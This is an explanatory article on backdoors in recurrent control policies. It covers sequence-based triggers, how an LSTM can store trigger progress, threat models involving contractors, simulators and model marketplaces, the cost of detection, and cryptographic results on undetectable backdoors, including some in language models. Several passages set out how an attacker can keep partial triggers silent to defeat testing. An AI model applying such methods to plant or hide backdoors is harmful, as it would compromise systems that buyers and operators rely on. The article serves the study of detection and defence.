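# Backdoors triggered by sequences of events in control policies with memory

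## Control policies with memory and how a backdoor gets into them

A control policy is the function that turns what an automatic controller observes into its next action. A thermostat's policy is very simple, but for harder tasks engineers often train a neural network to be the policy. A trained network can carry a backdoor, or trojan, which is behaviour that somebody deliberately put there and that stays dormant until a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. Most research on backdoors deals with triggers that fit into a single observation, such as a small patch in a camera image. In a policy with memory, the trigger can also be a sequence of events, none of which looks unusual on its own.

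### A controller with too few sensors

For example, a policy might control a heated tank in a chemical plant. Once a minute, it reads the tank's level and temperature from two sensors and sets the drain valve and the heater. Each batch lasts 100 minutes and is one *episode*. The policy earns a *reward* of 1 for every minute in which level and temperature both stay within a safe range and 0 otherwise, so a perfect episode scores 100.

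*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to increase that score. The policy runs through many episodes, usually in a simulator because an untrained policy would flood a real tank. The training algorithm keeps adjusting the network's weights so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. Nobody writes down the correct valve setting for any situation. The plant's owner states what the policy is for only through the reward, which is why tampering with rewards comes up so often in work on backdoors.

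Liquid also flows into the tank from upstream, and no sensor measures that inflow. When the level reads 60 per cent, the valve should open if the inflow is strong and close if it has nearly stopped. A policy that uses only the present reading must therefore get one of these cases wrong. This is called *partial observability*. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attribute it to occlusions and noisy sensors, and regard it as typical of real applications.

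The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019) writes it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, γ). In the tank, S is the set of possible states of the plant, including the inflow, and A is the set of valve and heater settings. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, and R gives the reward. Ω is the set of readings the sensors can produce, and O gives the probability of each reading in a given state after a given action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 minutes away has about 37 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total, E[Σ γ^t r_t].

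"Markov" means that the plant's next state depends only on its present state and the action taken. A controller that could read the full state would therefore not need earlier readings. The tank controller's sensors miss part of the state, so it uses earlier readings to infer some of what is missing. For example, if the level rose from 55 to 60 per cent in a minute with the valve half open, the inflow must be strong.

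Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same point with a small maze in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors at IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. An agent sees an object in a starting room, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at a T-junction. It cannot observe both places at once, so without memory it can only guess. Reese and colleagues concede that the maze is a mild test, since the agent has to store only one fact, once.

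### The recurrent policy

A *recurrent policy* carries a list of numbers, the hidden state h, from each time step to the next:

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)

a_t = g(h_t)

At time t the network combines the old hidden state with the new observation o_t and computes the action a_t from the result. Training fixes the functions f and g, and in normal use they don't change after delivery, but the hidden state h changes from minute to minute. In the tank policy, some combination of the numbers in h will probably come to track the trend in the level, and so the inflow, but nobody chooses which combination does this, and nobody can identify it just by looking at the numbers.

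The simplest recurrent networks lose information fast. As Yang and colleagues explain, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, was the answer to this. An LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state c, and regulates it with three gates. The values of a gate lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes them afresh at each step from the current observation and its own previous output:

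c_t = forget_t ⊙ c_{t-1} + input_t ⊙ new_t

h_t = output_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and new_t is candidate content the network computes from the latest observation and its previous output. The input gate sets how much of that content enters the cell state, and the forget gate sets how much of the old content remains. The output gate sets how much of the cell state can affect the action at this step. In the broad sense, an LSTM's "hidden state" includes both c and h, since the policy carries both forward.

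With the forget gate at 0.5, an entry in the cell state keeps less than a thousandth of its value after ten steps. At 0.99, it keeps 90 per cent after ten steps and 37 per cent after a hundred, which is a whole batch. If the output gate stays near zero in the meantime, the stored value has almost no effect on what the policy does. Training a network to retain values this long is difficult, and Yu and colleagues limited their triggers to at most ten time steps because longer memories need more neurons and more training. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common alternative, serves the same purpose with fewer gates and no separate cell state.

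### Backdoors, adversarial examples and plain faults

Reese and colleagues define a trojan as a backdoor that makes a network behave in a specific way when a specific trigger appears, and they add that this is awkward for anyone who has to find one. A tank overflow, for example, can have several causes that look alike on the plant floor. It may be an ordinary training fault, if the plant produced cold feed and the simulator never did. A saboteur may instead have computed small sensor offsets that throw off an honestly trained policy. Such an input is an *adversarial example*, which exploits an existing weakness and adds nothing to the network. The overflow points to a backdoor only if someone arranged the training, or edited the weights, so that a chosen trigger would cause it.

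*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) proposes that the trigger should leave the score of an honestly trained policy almost unchanged, so that any collapse in the suspect policy's score must come from its training. This criterion is sensible, but applying it requires the trigger and an honestly trained version of the same policy, and a buyer has neither.

Trojans were hard to distinguish from ordinary flaws even in TrojAI, where the evaluators built the test models and knew which ones contained trojans. The evaluators trained the models for high accuracy and robustness to adversarial examples to make the distinction clearer. Reese and colleagues still report that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme, often because a detector had picked up ordinary errors. They also describe "natural trojans", such as a learned association between cows and grass, which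 an attacker can exploit much as if someone had planted it. A search that looks only at behaviour can therefore find an input that triggers misbehaviour, but it cannot show that anyone intended it.

### Who could plant one, and what a buyer can check

A contractor who trains the policy is in the strongest position to insert a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues assume an attacker inside the training provider who can alter the observations, actions and rewards at every step. Yu and colleagues assume a similar arrangement, in which the customer lacks the skills or computing power to train the policy. An attacker may need less control than this. In the TrojAI work on reinforcement learning, changing the reward function alone was often enough.

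A backdoor can also come from the supplier of a ready-made policy. Yang and colleagues imagine a seller in a model marketplace whose policy does well in every scenario the buyer thinks of testing. The seller does not need to have trained the policy to add a backdoor. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, altered the weights of finished policies in minutes of computing time, without any training data. They point out that an attacker could upload the altered copy to a public repository under a deceptively similar name. An employee with legitimate access to the weights could do comparable damage, and *TrojanTO* (2025) includes this case among its scenarios. Vyas and colleagues also hid a backdoor in a software component that stores experience during training. Every policy trained with that component inherits the backdoor, so retraining from scratch does not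 help as long as the component stays in place.

A less obvious way to plant a backdoor is through the simulator. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who releases a doctored simulator but can neither see nor change the rewards, which the victim computes separately. The simulator changed only superficial features of the observations and how it carried out some actions. In three simulated robot tasks, with the trigger in 1 per cent of time steps, the resulting policies took the attacker's chosen action in 92 to 99 per cent of triggered states. Policies from the same kind of training also misbehaved on physical robots. One drove into crossing traffic, and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was delivering.

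When a policy learns from recorded data instead of a simulator, an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the data. *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites one such attack, BAFFLE, which alters a small fraction of the dataset. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker is a purchased policy that controls another agent in the victim's training environment and influences the victim only through that agent's actions.

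The buyer sees much less than any of these people. Reese and colleagues treat the normal buyer as a procurement office that must validate a third party's model with little or no access to the training data. The office can compare the network's architecture with the published design, which they consider fairly easy, but this would not reveal a backdoor in the weights of an ordinary LSTM. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to choose an ordinary LSTM because an odd architecture would arouse suspicion. According to Vyas and colleagues, users rarely examine architecture or components anyway, and instead test whether the policy performs well in their own environment. The defender in *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) has no access to the weights or training data and can only try out input sequences in a simulator.

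If the backdoor comes from the simulator, the buyer has no clean environment to compare against. Rathbun and colleagues therefore recommend open-source or in-house simulators whose code the buyer can read, though they admit that a buyer who reads the code can still miss a backdoor.

### Clean performance and attack success rate

Papers on backdoors nearly always report two numbers. *Clean performance* is how well the backdoored policy does its task when no trigger occurs, compared with a policy trained without a backdoor. The *attack success rate* is the share of trigger presentations that produce the malicious behaviour. Li and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a constrained optimisation. The attacker maximises the probability that the policy picks the target action in a triggered state, while keeping the policy's expected total reward from normal states within a small margin ε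 of a backdoor-free policy's.

Suppose a policy without the backdoor averages 95 points per batch in the tank and the delivered policy averages 94, so the delivered policy's clean performance is 99 per cent of the normal level. A tester who knows the trigger then presents it in 50 more batches. The policy shuts the drain valve, as the attacker wanted, in 47 of them, giving an attack success rate of 94 per cent. The tank overflows in only 40, so a study that counts overflows would report 80 per cent. Published studies also use different criteria. Kiourti and colleagues count how often the policy takes the target action while the trigger is present. For robots with continuous controls, Rathbun and colleagues count an action as a success if every component is within 0.2 of the target. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

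Suppose a buyer who does not know the trigger runs 500 acceptance batches, and the trigger occurs by chance in one batch in 10,000. The probability that it occurs during the test is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 per cent. If it occurs once and that batch scores zero, the average falls by 94/500, or about 0.19 points. With a standard deviation of 8 points between batches, the average of 500 has a standard error of 0.36, so the buyer could not distinguish the drop from ordinary variation. A buyer who looked at the worst batch instead of the average would notice the zero, but would then have to work out whether it was a fault. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing the trigger at least once, the buyer would need about 30,000 batches, which would take nearly six years on one real tank. An attacker can also pick a trigger that never occurs by chance, which ordinary testing will not find however long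 it runs.

Published scores show that a good average return is little evidence against a careful backdoor. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the backdoored policies of Rathbun and colleagues averaged a clean return of 2,322, against 2,085 for honestly trained ones, with standard deviations of around 300. A buyer who went by the average would have preferred the backdoored policy. A good average does rule out cruder attacks that sharply lower the clean return. In a robot task at a road crossing, a rival method that they tested for comparison reached 99.8 per cent attack success but lowered the clean return from 238 to 159.

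### Triggers that fit in one observation

Early work on game-playing agents shows the simpler kind of backdoor, which has a *single-step trigger* that can be recognised in one observation. Kiourti and colleagues trained policies on six Atari games, using a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen as the trigger. For their targeted attacks, they needed the patch in as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent). The trained policies took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the patch was present.

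In Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle, they also counted how many states passed before the policy lost a life, both with the patch in every state and without it.

| Policy | Mean states until a life is lost, patch always present | Without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, attacker controls observations, actions and rewards | 24 | 660 |
| Backdoored, attacker controls observations and rewards only | 26 | 621 |
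| Honestly trained | 723 | 613 |

An acceptance test measures the values in the right-hand column, which do not distinguish the policies because their standard deviations run from 364 to 472. With the patch on screen, the backdoored policies missed the ball almost immediately, since only about 20 states pass between paddle strokes.

Single-step attacks have since reached nearly perfect success rates in their own evaluations. Li and colleagues reported rates of up to 99.94 per cent in 2025, with nearly normal task performance. Rathbun and colleagues reached 97.6 to 99.9 per cent on four Atari games in 2026, and *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports nearly 100 per cent on twelve.

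The Breakout attack had a weakness that its success rate doesn't measure, because the patch had to stay on screen in every state until the ball was lost. A recording of those two dozen states would contain the complete trigger in each one. Yang and colleagues observed that, in the backdoors known up to 2019, behaviour returned to normal as soon as the trigger left the input.

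## How memory turns a sequence into a trigger

A policy with memory can store the fact that its trigger appeared, so it can keep misbehaving after the trigger is gone. It can also respond to a pattern spread across several observations. Published attacks use these two abilities in three designs, and each design leaves different evidence.

### Three designs

Yang and colleagues designed a backdoor whose trigger enters the agent's view for a single time step, after which the policy keeps pursuing the attacker's goal. In the tank, one odd temperature reading at minute 12 could make the policy keep the drain valve shut for the rest of the batch. The policy can recognise this trigger without memory, but it needs memory to continue the attack afterwards. Yang and colleagues also describe a second trigger that can switch the policy back to normal, and a way to make the policy wait after the first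 trigger until a critical decision comes up. If the policy waits, an investigator who studied the minutes just before an overflow would find nothing wrong with the readings.

Yu and colleagues built a trigger from relations among several successive observations. After the trigger appears, the policy misbehaves for a number of steps that the attacker fixes in advance. They put the trigger into inputs that the policy cannot influence, such as the jobs that customers send to a cloud service, so the policy's actions cannot disrupt the pattern. Any customer can send jobs, so an attacker can deliver the trigger without tampering with a sensor.

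In the remaining design, the trigger is a series of actions by another agent. *Plan2Cleanse* takes this design from BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player games, in which an opponent makes certain moves and the backdoored policy switches to behaviour that loses quickly. The attacker only has to play legal moves. *Plan2Cleanse* writes the backdoored policy as two policies joined together:

π_Trojan(s) = π_win(s) if s is a normal state

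π_Trojan(s) = π_fail(s) if s is a triggered state

A patch in an image is then a trigger of length one. In this notation the policy depends only on the current state, because the state includes whether the trigger has occurred. This is convenient for planning a search, but it doesn't specify where that information is stored. It must be in the policy's hidden state, the observations or the environment.

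Yang and colleagues' trigger would appear in full in a single entry of an observation log. To find the trigger in the other two designs, an investigator has to know which entries to compare.

### The hidden state as a state machine

Suppose an attacker wants the tank policy to shut the drain valve after the level has risen, risen again and then fallen. The policy needs a finite state machine to track how much of the pattern has occurred.

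| Progress | If the level rises | If the level falls | Drain valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (nothing matched) | go to 1 | stay at 0 | normal |
| 1 (one rise) | go to 2 | back to 0 | normal |
| 2 (two rises) | stay at 2 | go to 3 | normal |
| 3 (complete) | stay at 3 | stay at 3 | shut |

The counter advances on a matching step and usually resets to 0 on any other. The exception is a third rise in a row, when the counter stays at 2 because the last two readings still show two rises. If it reset to 0, it would miss the pattern in the sequence rise, rise, rise, fall. Once the counter reaches 3, it stays there, so the effect persists. For an effect of limited length, a countdown replaces the last row. Yu and colleagues' first trigger takes four readings and its effect lasts seven steps, so a machine with 11 states could track it (four for progress and seven for the countdown).

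The machine also needs a few stored readings, because "rises" is a relation between the present level and the previous one. (This pattern would be useless to an attacker in any case. If rises and falls were equally likely, it would turn up by chance in one window out of eight.)

An LSTM can store progress through a trigger sequence in an entry of its cell state. The input gate lets a matching step raise this entry, a forget gate near 0 clears it after a mismatch, and a forget gate near 1 preserves it. In a standard LSTM, the gates do not take the cell state as a direct input, so progress that affects the next transition must normally appear in the hidden state h. The layer that converts h into an action can still ignore this progress until the sequence is complete. In the ideal case for the attacker, a partial trigger therefore changes the network's internal values but not its behaviour.

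Nobody has to program the policy to track the trigger, because it learns to do so in training. Yang and colleagues describe the attack as a POMDP whose state has an extra element recording whether the trigger has appeared. Later observations do not show this element, but the reward depends on it. The unmeasured inflow into the tank is also hidden and also affects the reward, so training that makes the policy's hidden state track the inflow will make it track the trigger too. Yu and colleagues change a reward r, which lies between 0 and 1, to 1 − r for a fixed number of steps after the trigger. The policy must then track a different hidden quantity, the number of those steps that remain.

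A trained network will only approximate the table, because its hidden state holds continuous numbers and its boundaries between "match" and "mismatch" can be blurred. Yang and colleagues list this as a difficulty for the attacker, since unintended patterns can switch a backdoor on or off and reveal it. Attackers have responded by training against near-miss sequences. The machine is therefore best read as a description of what a recurrent policy can do, and finding out what a particular network does would take experiments on it.

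### Doing without recurrence

A policy without a hidden state can respond to a sequence if its input includes past observations. Designers often do this by stacking, which means feeding the network the last k observations together. Agents for Atari games, for example, conventionally receive four frames at a time. A trigger that fits into the stack becomes a pattern in one large input. In principle, a tool that detects single-step triggers could look for this pattern, although it would have to search an input k times as large.

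Stacking also makes the effect persist, but only briefly. With k stacked observations, a four-step trigger stays fully visible for k − 3 decisions, including the one at which it is completed. Ten observations would therefore be enough for the seven-step effect of Yu and colleagues' first trigger. The tank policy would need either a memory or a stack of about 90 readings to misbehave for the remaining 88 minutes of a batch.

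The physical world can also store the information. If the trigger's last step leaves an opponent lying on the ground, a policy without memory can react to the opponent's posture for as long as it lies there. A policy can also store the information through its own actions. If the tank's sensors reported the valve's position, a policy could respond to a trigger by setting the valve to 37 per cent, a value it never otherwise uses, and then treat that reading as the signal to keep misbehaving.

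Such traces work only if normal operation does not also produce them. Otherwise the policy misbehaves without the trigger, and its clean performance falls. The traces must also preserve enough detail to identify the trigger. The cloud scheduler sees the waiting time at all but one of its machines, but each waiting time combines the effects of many earlier jobs, so the trigger's four job sizes generally cannot be recovered from it. A sequence trigger therefore does not strictly require recurrence, but recurrence removes the need for a trace that meets both conditions.

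### The trigger as a formula

Yu and colleagues define a temporal-pattern trigger as a logical formula over the readings in a window. The smallest piece is a constraint on two readings:

φ(i,j) := f(s_i, s_j) ~ c

Here f is an arithmetic operation such as subtraction, ~ is a comparison such as "less than", and c is a constant. A trigger τ then takes one of three forms, separated here by vertical bars:

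τ := φ(i,j) | φ(i,j) ⊗ φ(k,s) | ite(φ(i,j), φ(k,s), φ(p,q))

The symbol ⊗ stands for "and" or "or", and *ite* means "if the first constraint holds, require the second, otherwise the third". All four triggers in their experiments use only differences between readings. The first, for four successive jobs with sizes d0 to d3, reads:

−3 < d1 − d0 < −2.6

90 < d2 − d1 < 100

−25 < d3 − d2 < −12

70 < d3 − d0 < 79

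Because only differences count, adding 5 to all four sizes gives another valid trigger. The formula describes a continuous family of sequences, so a filter that blocked one of them would leave the others. Another trigger uses the if-then-else form. If an earlier drop exceeded 6 units, the last job must be 43 to 50 units larger than the one before it. Otherwise, it must be 85 to 90 units smaller. This trigger requires a state machine with separate branches, and it was the slowest of the four to train.

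Yu and colleagues say that such a trigger is invisible at any single decision. We can check this for the first trigger because they draw job sizes from a normal distribution with mean 200 and standard deviation 20 (in millions of instructions). The check assumes that the numbers in the formula are job sizes in these units and that the sizes are independent, neither of which they state explicitly.

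The sequence 159, 156.2, 251, 234 satisfies the formula. Its successive differences are −2.8, 94.8 and −17, and the last value is 75 above the first. The most extreme value, 251, is 2.55 standard deviations from the mean, and about one job in 93 is at least that far out. Jobs arrive at 10 to 30 a second, so an alarm set to catch this value would go off every few seconds. The attacker can't avoid slightly unusual sizes, because a jump of more than 90 means that one of the two middle jobs must be at least 45 units from the mean. But about one job in 41 is that far out anyway, so the claim holds for single observations.

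A simple monitor that compared each job's size with the previous one's and flagged upward jumps of 90 or more would catch every presentation of this trigger, which contains a jump of 94.8. The difference between two independent job sizes has a standard deviation of 20√2, or about 28.3, so the trigger's jump is about 3.4 standard deviations. But jumps of 90 or more also occur by chance about once in 1,400 jobs. The monitor would raise a false alarm every 46 to 137 seconds, and the operator would have to find the real trigger among 600 to 1,900 alarms a day.

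The complete pattern is far rarer. Its probability is the joint normal density of the three successive differences, integrated over the region the formula allows. That region is 0.4 units wide in the first difference and covers about 80 square units in the other two, so its volume is about 32. The density averages about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ there, which gives a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, or one window in 70 million. Every new job completes a window, so at 10 to 30 jobs a second the trigger would occur by accident about once every 27 to 82 days of continuous operation. In a simulated run of 1,000 jobs, the chance is about one in 71,000.

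These figures are rough. Customers often submit similar jobs together, and if neighbouring job sizes are positively correlated, a jump of 90 is even rarer. The calculation also covers only sequences that match the formula exactly. If the trained network reacts to near misses as well, accidental triggers will be more frequent.

### What a search would cost

A pattern that is rare in normal traffic may be much easier to find through deliberate testing. Suppose a tester draws four job sizes uniformly at random from 140 to 260, a range that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean. The trigger then appears about once in 260,000 attempts, some 270 times as often as in normal traffic, because large jumps are now common. A fast simulator can run that many attempts. The main difficulty is longer triggers, because each added step multiplies the number of attempts needed.

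A trigger of five steps with 10 options at each step has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, and a tester who tries them in random order needs about 50,000 attempts on average. If each correct partial trigger visibly changes the policy's behaviour, the tester can find the steps one at a time, like a thief opening a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit. Each step then takes at most 10 attempts, so the whole trigger takes at most 50. In general, for b options and n steps, the maximum number of attempts falls from b^n to b × n. With ten steps of 10 options each, it falls from 10 billion to 100.

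The number of trials therefore depends on how easily the tester can detect the change. Suppose a correct partial trigger only raises the probability of some action from 50 to 55 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, detecting this difference four times out of five takes about 1,560 trials per option. Testing all 50 options then takes 78,000 trials, which is hardly better than blind search. A ten-step trigger would take about 156,000 trials, which is still far fewer than blind search would need. If partial triggers don't change behaviour at all, as in the ideal state machine above, the tester has to search blindly through the b^n possible sequences.

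Defences that only observe behaviour depend mainly on whether a partial trigger changes that behaviour. The tree search in *Plan2Cleanse*, for example, looks for opponent actions that lower the policy's total reward. If a partial trigger leaves the reward unchanged, the search has no guidance until it happens to find the complete sequence. An attacker therefore has a clear reason to train the policy not to respond to partial triggers. How far a network can be trained to suppress every such response is an empirical question that the counting argument does not answer.

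### Cryptographic limits on detection

Cryptography can make such a search practically impossible for some models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first precise definitions. They call a backdoor undetectable, relative to a given honest training algorithm, if no efficient test A can distinguish the backdoored model h̃ from an honestly trained model h:

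|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

The security parameter n works like the length of a key. The right-hand side means that the test's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. The test can only submit inputs and see outputs in the black-box version, but it receives all the weights in the white-box version.

Their black-box construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. A circuit running alongside the classifier treats each input as a message with a signature attached, and takes over the output if the signature is valid. Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ. The only assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.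 Finding the trigger piece by piece, like picking a lock, fails here because the circuit does not respond to a partly correct signature.

Someone who can read the weights may still notice the circuit. Goldwasser and colleagues could prove white-box undetectability only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker trains these networks honestly on unaltered data and manipulates only the random numbers. The proofs assume that certain lattice problems are hard and that planted cliques in graphs are hard to find.

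Later work has qualified both of these white-box results. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage, since an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong. For the other network, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a test's advantage goes to zero, but not as fast as the cryptographic definition requires.

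Later papers extended the white-box guarantee to more models, but each extension has a drawback. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues allow any training method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is unintelligible. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the type of obfuscation the proof requires is still far too inefficient for practical use.

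Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep feedforward networks in which the first layer is a fixed random projection, the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers. Their guarantee is statistical, so even an observer with unlimited computing power cannot reliably tell the backdoored model from the clean one. But the backdoor key lets its holder produce pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output, which is quite different from a trigger that makes a controller shut a valve. Eggen and colleagues work with ordinary trained image classifiers, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer, but they only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable.

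None of these theorems is about a recurrent policy trained by reinforcement learning, but some of the black-box argument probably carries over. Over a fixed number of steps, a recurrent policy is a function from a sequence of observations to an action, and a sufficiently large one could in principle contain a signature check. Memory might even make the attack feasible on a controller with few sensors. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the input must be longer than the security parameter, and they mention 2,048 as a possible value. Two tank sensors with 16-bit readings supply 32 bits a minute, so a 2,048-bit input would take 64 minutes to arrive. The attacker would have to control every bit of those readings and write the check directly into the weights. The closest existing construction is for language models, which also read sequences. Eggen and colleagues report that Draguns and colleagues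 (2024) compiled cryptographic functions into a transformer so that no efficient search can trigger the backdoor, even with access to the weights. The construction does not make the backdoor's presence undetectable to someone who has the weights.

An easier task for the defender is to judge a single input while the model is running. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a game. The attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger, and then supplies a second function that gives a different answer on that trigger but differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. With unlimited computing power, the defender can recognise the trigger almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC, where VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class of functions, the largest number of inputs to which the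 class can assign every possible combination of labels. With realistic computing power, a defence exists for every efficiently learnable class but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

For a recurrent policy, the "input" in this game would have to be the whole history of observations. The result also depends on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who could choose the trigger would win too easily, and the attacker does choose it in Yu and colleagues' attack.

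An attacker who has to rely on training is weaker than one who can write the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose trigger rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Training on those examples produces a network that recognises the trigger, so the training procedure is a way to learn the rule. A defender with access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. A rule too hard for anyone to learn is therefore also too hard to install this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the text, the success rates of the attack and of the defender's recovery of the rule rose together. When the key was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

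Yu and colleagues' formulas consist of a few inequalities, which are easy to learn from examples, so their backdoors are probably recoverable. This is an inference, because their attack changes rewards and the policy generates its own training data by acting. Kaneko extends the theorem to datasets computed from labelled examples, including the preference data used to train language models, but does not discuss control policies. The theorem also assumes that labelled triggers are available. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide them and that an attacker can make them scarce. A defender who has only ordinary job traffic would have one unlabelled example of Yu and colleagues' first trigger in every 70 million windows.

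## Experiments on single recurrent agents

Training alone can produce a backdoor whose effect outlasts its trigger. Yang and colleagues showed this in 2019 with an agent that walks across a square grid. It starts in the bottom row and must reach the top right corner without falling into holes, whose positions change each episode. The attacker wants the agent to go to the top left corner instead after it sees the trigger, a coloured patch shown for one time step. The agent observes only a 3-by-3 window around itself, so it needs memory even for the normal task.

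Some training episodes were normal. In the others, the patch appeared at a random moment, and from then on the reward favoured the attacker's corner. Backdoored agents took longer to train than agents without backdoors, but Yang and colleagues trained them successfully with most of the network configurations they tried.

They then compared a backdoored agent with an honestly trained one. Both had two LSTM layers, with 64 and 32 units, and were trained on 17-by-17 grids with 30 holes. On such grids without the patch, their success rates over 1,000 trials were 94.8 and 93.4 per cent. The paper attributes both figures to the backdoored agent, but judging by the order in which it introduces the agents, 94.8 per cent probably belongs to the honest one. The gap of 1.4 points is only 1.3 times its standard error, so a buyer who tested on these grids could not have told the agents apart.

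### Where the backdoor misfired

The differences appeared when Yang and colleagues changed the grid size. In the last column of this table, success means reaching the attacker's corner.

| Grid | Holes | Honest agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, no patch | Backdoored agent, patch shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 7 | 92.8% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| 11 × 11 | 22 | 85.6% | 93.9% | 70.1% |
| 19 × 19 | 19 | 99.5% | 96.2% | 99.4% |
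| 23 × 23 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 23 × 23 | 23 | 99.4% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| 27 × 27 | 27 | 99.8% | 79.5% | 99.6% |

The patch often failed on the smallest grids. Yang and colleagues suggest this happened because the LSTM's cell states had not yet settled when the patch appeared.

On the largest grids, the backdoor activated without the patch. In the empty 23-by-23 grid, the agent walked to the attacker's corner in all 1,000 trials, but every trial was identical because there were no holes to rearrange, so the result amounts to a single failure. The 27-by-27 grid provides better evidence because its holes moved between trials. The backdoored agent failed there in 20.5 per cent of trials without the patch. The table doesn't separate falls from wrong corners, but the same agent failed in only 0.4 per cent of trials with the patch, so it was good at avoiding holes. Most of the failures without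 the patch were therefore presumably walks to the attacker's corner.

A buyer could have found this problem with only twenty trials on 27-by-27 grids. The agent would have had a 99 per cent chance of failing at least once, compared with about 4 per cent for the honest agent. But the buyer might have attributed the failures to poor generalisation, since the seller had trained the agent on smaller grids.

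Yang and colleagues attribute these misfires to "unintentional triggers", sequences of common observations and actions that happen to switch the agent's destination. The trigger they designed fits into one observation, but the agent also learned to respond to sequences that nobody designed as triggers. They expect that an attacker could reduce misfires by training on more varied grids or by penalizing the agent heavily for each one. However, a penalty that makes the agent more cautious about false triggers will also make it miss more real ones.

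### The cells that stored the destination

To find out how the agent remembered the patch, Yang and colleagues recorded the values inside both networks. They ran each agent 350 times without the patch and 350 times with it, on 27-by-27 grids with roughly 90 to 100 holes. The patch always appeared at step 12, so they could average the runs and compare the curves.

In both agents, some units reacted strongly to the patch and soon returned to their normal range, which Yang and colleagues call an impulse response, while others hardly reacted. The backdoored agent also had units with a step response, which left their normal range when the patch appeared and stayed outside it for a long time.

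The honest agent's lack of step responses is weak evidence, since its reward had never depended on the patch and training therefore gave no incentive to remember it. Yang and colleagues learned more by manually changing the values of the step-response units while the backdoored agent was walking. These edits could redirect the agent from either corner to the other, and it still avoided the holes. The units therefore helped determine the destination and did not merely change along with it. Yang and colleagues observed something similar in other backdoored agents, but they don't say how many edits they tried or how many worked.

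The same units were involved in the misfires. In the empty 23-by-23 grid, the value of a cell that stored the destination rose suddenly at about step 24, although no patch had appeared. In another run, the patch had activated the backdoor, but the cell's value dropped at about step 20 and the agent failed to reach the attacker's corner. Yang and colleagues suspect the LSTM's gates, because the cell loses the stored destination in a single step if the input gate suddenly opens fully or the forget gate falls close to zero.

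They suggest a monitor that watches the internal values during operation and resets any that move into an abnormal range. They also warn that a step response doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. An agent without a backdoor that is leaving a long dead end may have to remember for many steps that it is on its way out, and some cell has to store this. If the monitor reset that cell, the agent would turn round and walk back into the dead end.

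### A lava pattern that is not a sequence

Papers that cite *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) do not always describe its trigger correctly. Yu and colleagues call it "a sequence of action following a specific pattern" in one passage, but elsewhere list it among the triggers that are visible in a single observation. They also say that the attack was on an LSTM policy.

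The main example in Ashcraft and Karra's original paper involves a single-step trigger and a policy without memory. A river of lava with one gap separates the agent from its goal on a grid, and three extra lava squares lie somewhere on the grid. When they form a cross or a "T" with the river, the agent is supposed to walk into the lava of that pattern. The agent observes a 7-by-7 area in front of it, and the reward changes once the pattern appears in one of these observations. Lava doesn't move, so the pattern will usually stay in view as the agent approaches it. Ashcraft and Karra also left the recurrent part out of the standard network they used.

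The agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the pattern and walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 episodes that contained it. With so few episodes, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 91 to 99 per cent and 87 to 98 per cent respectively.

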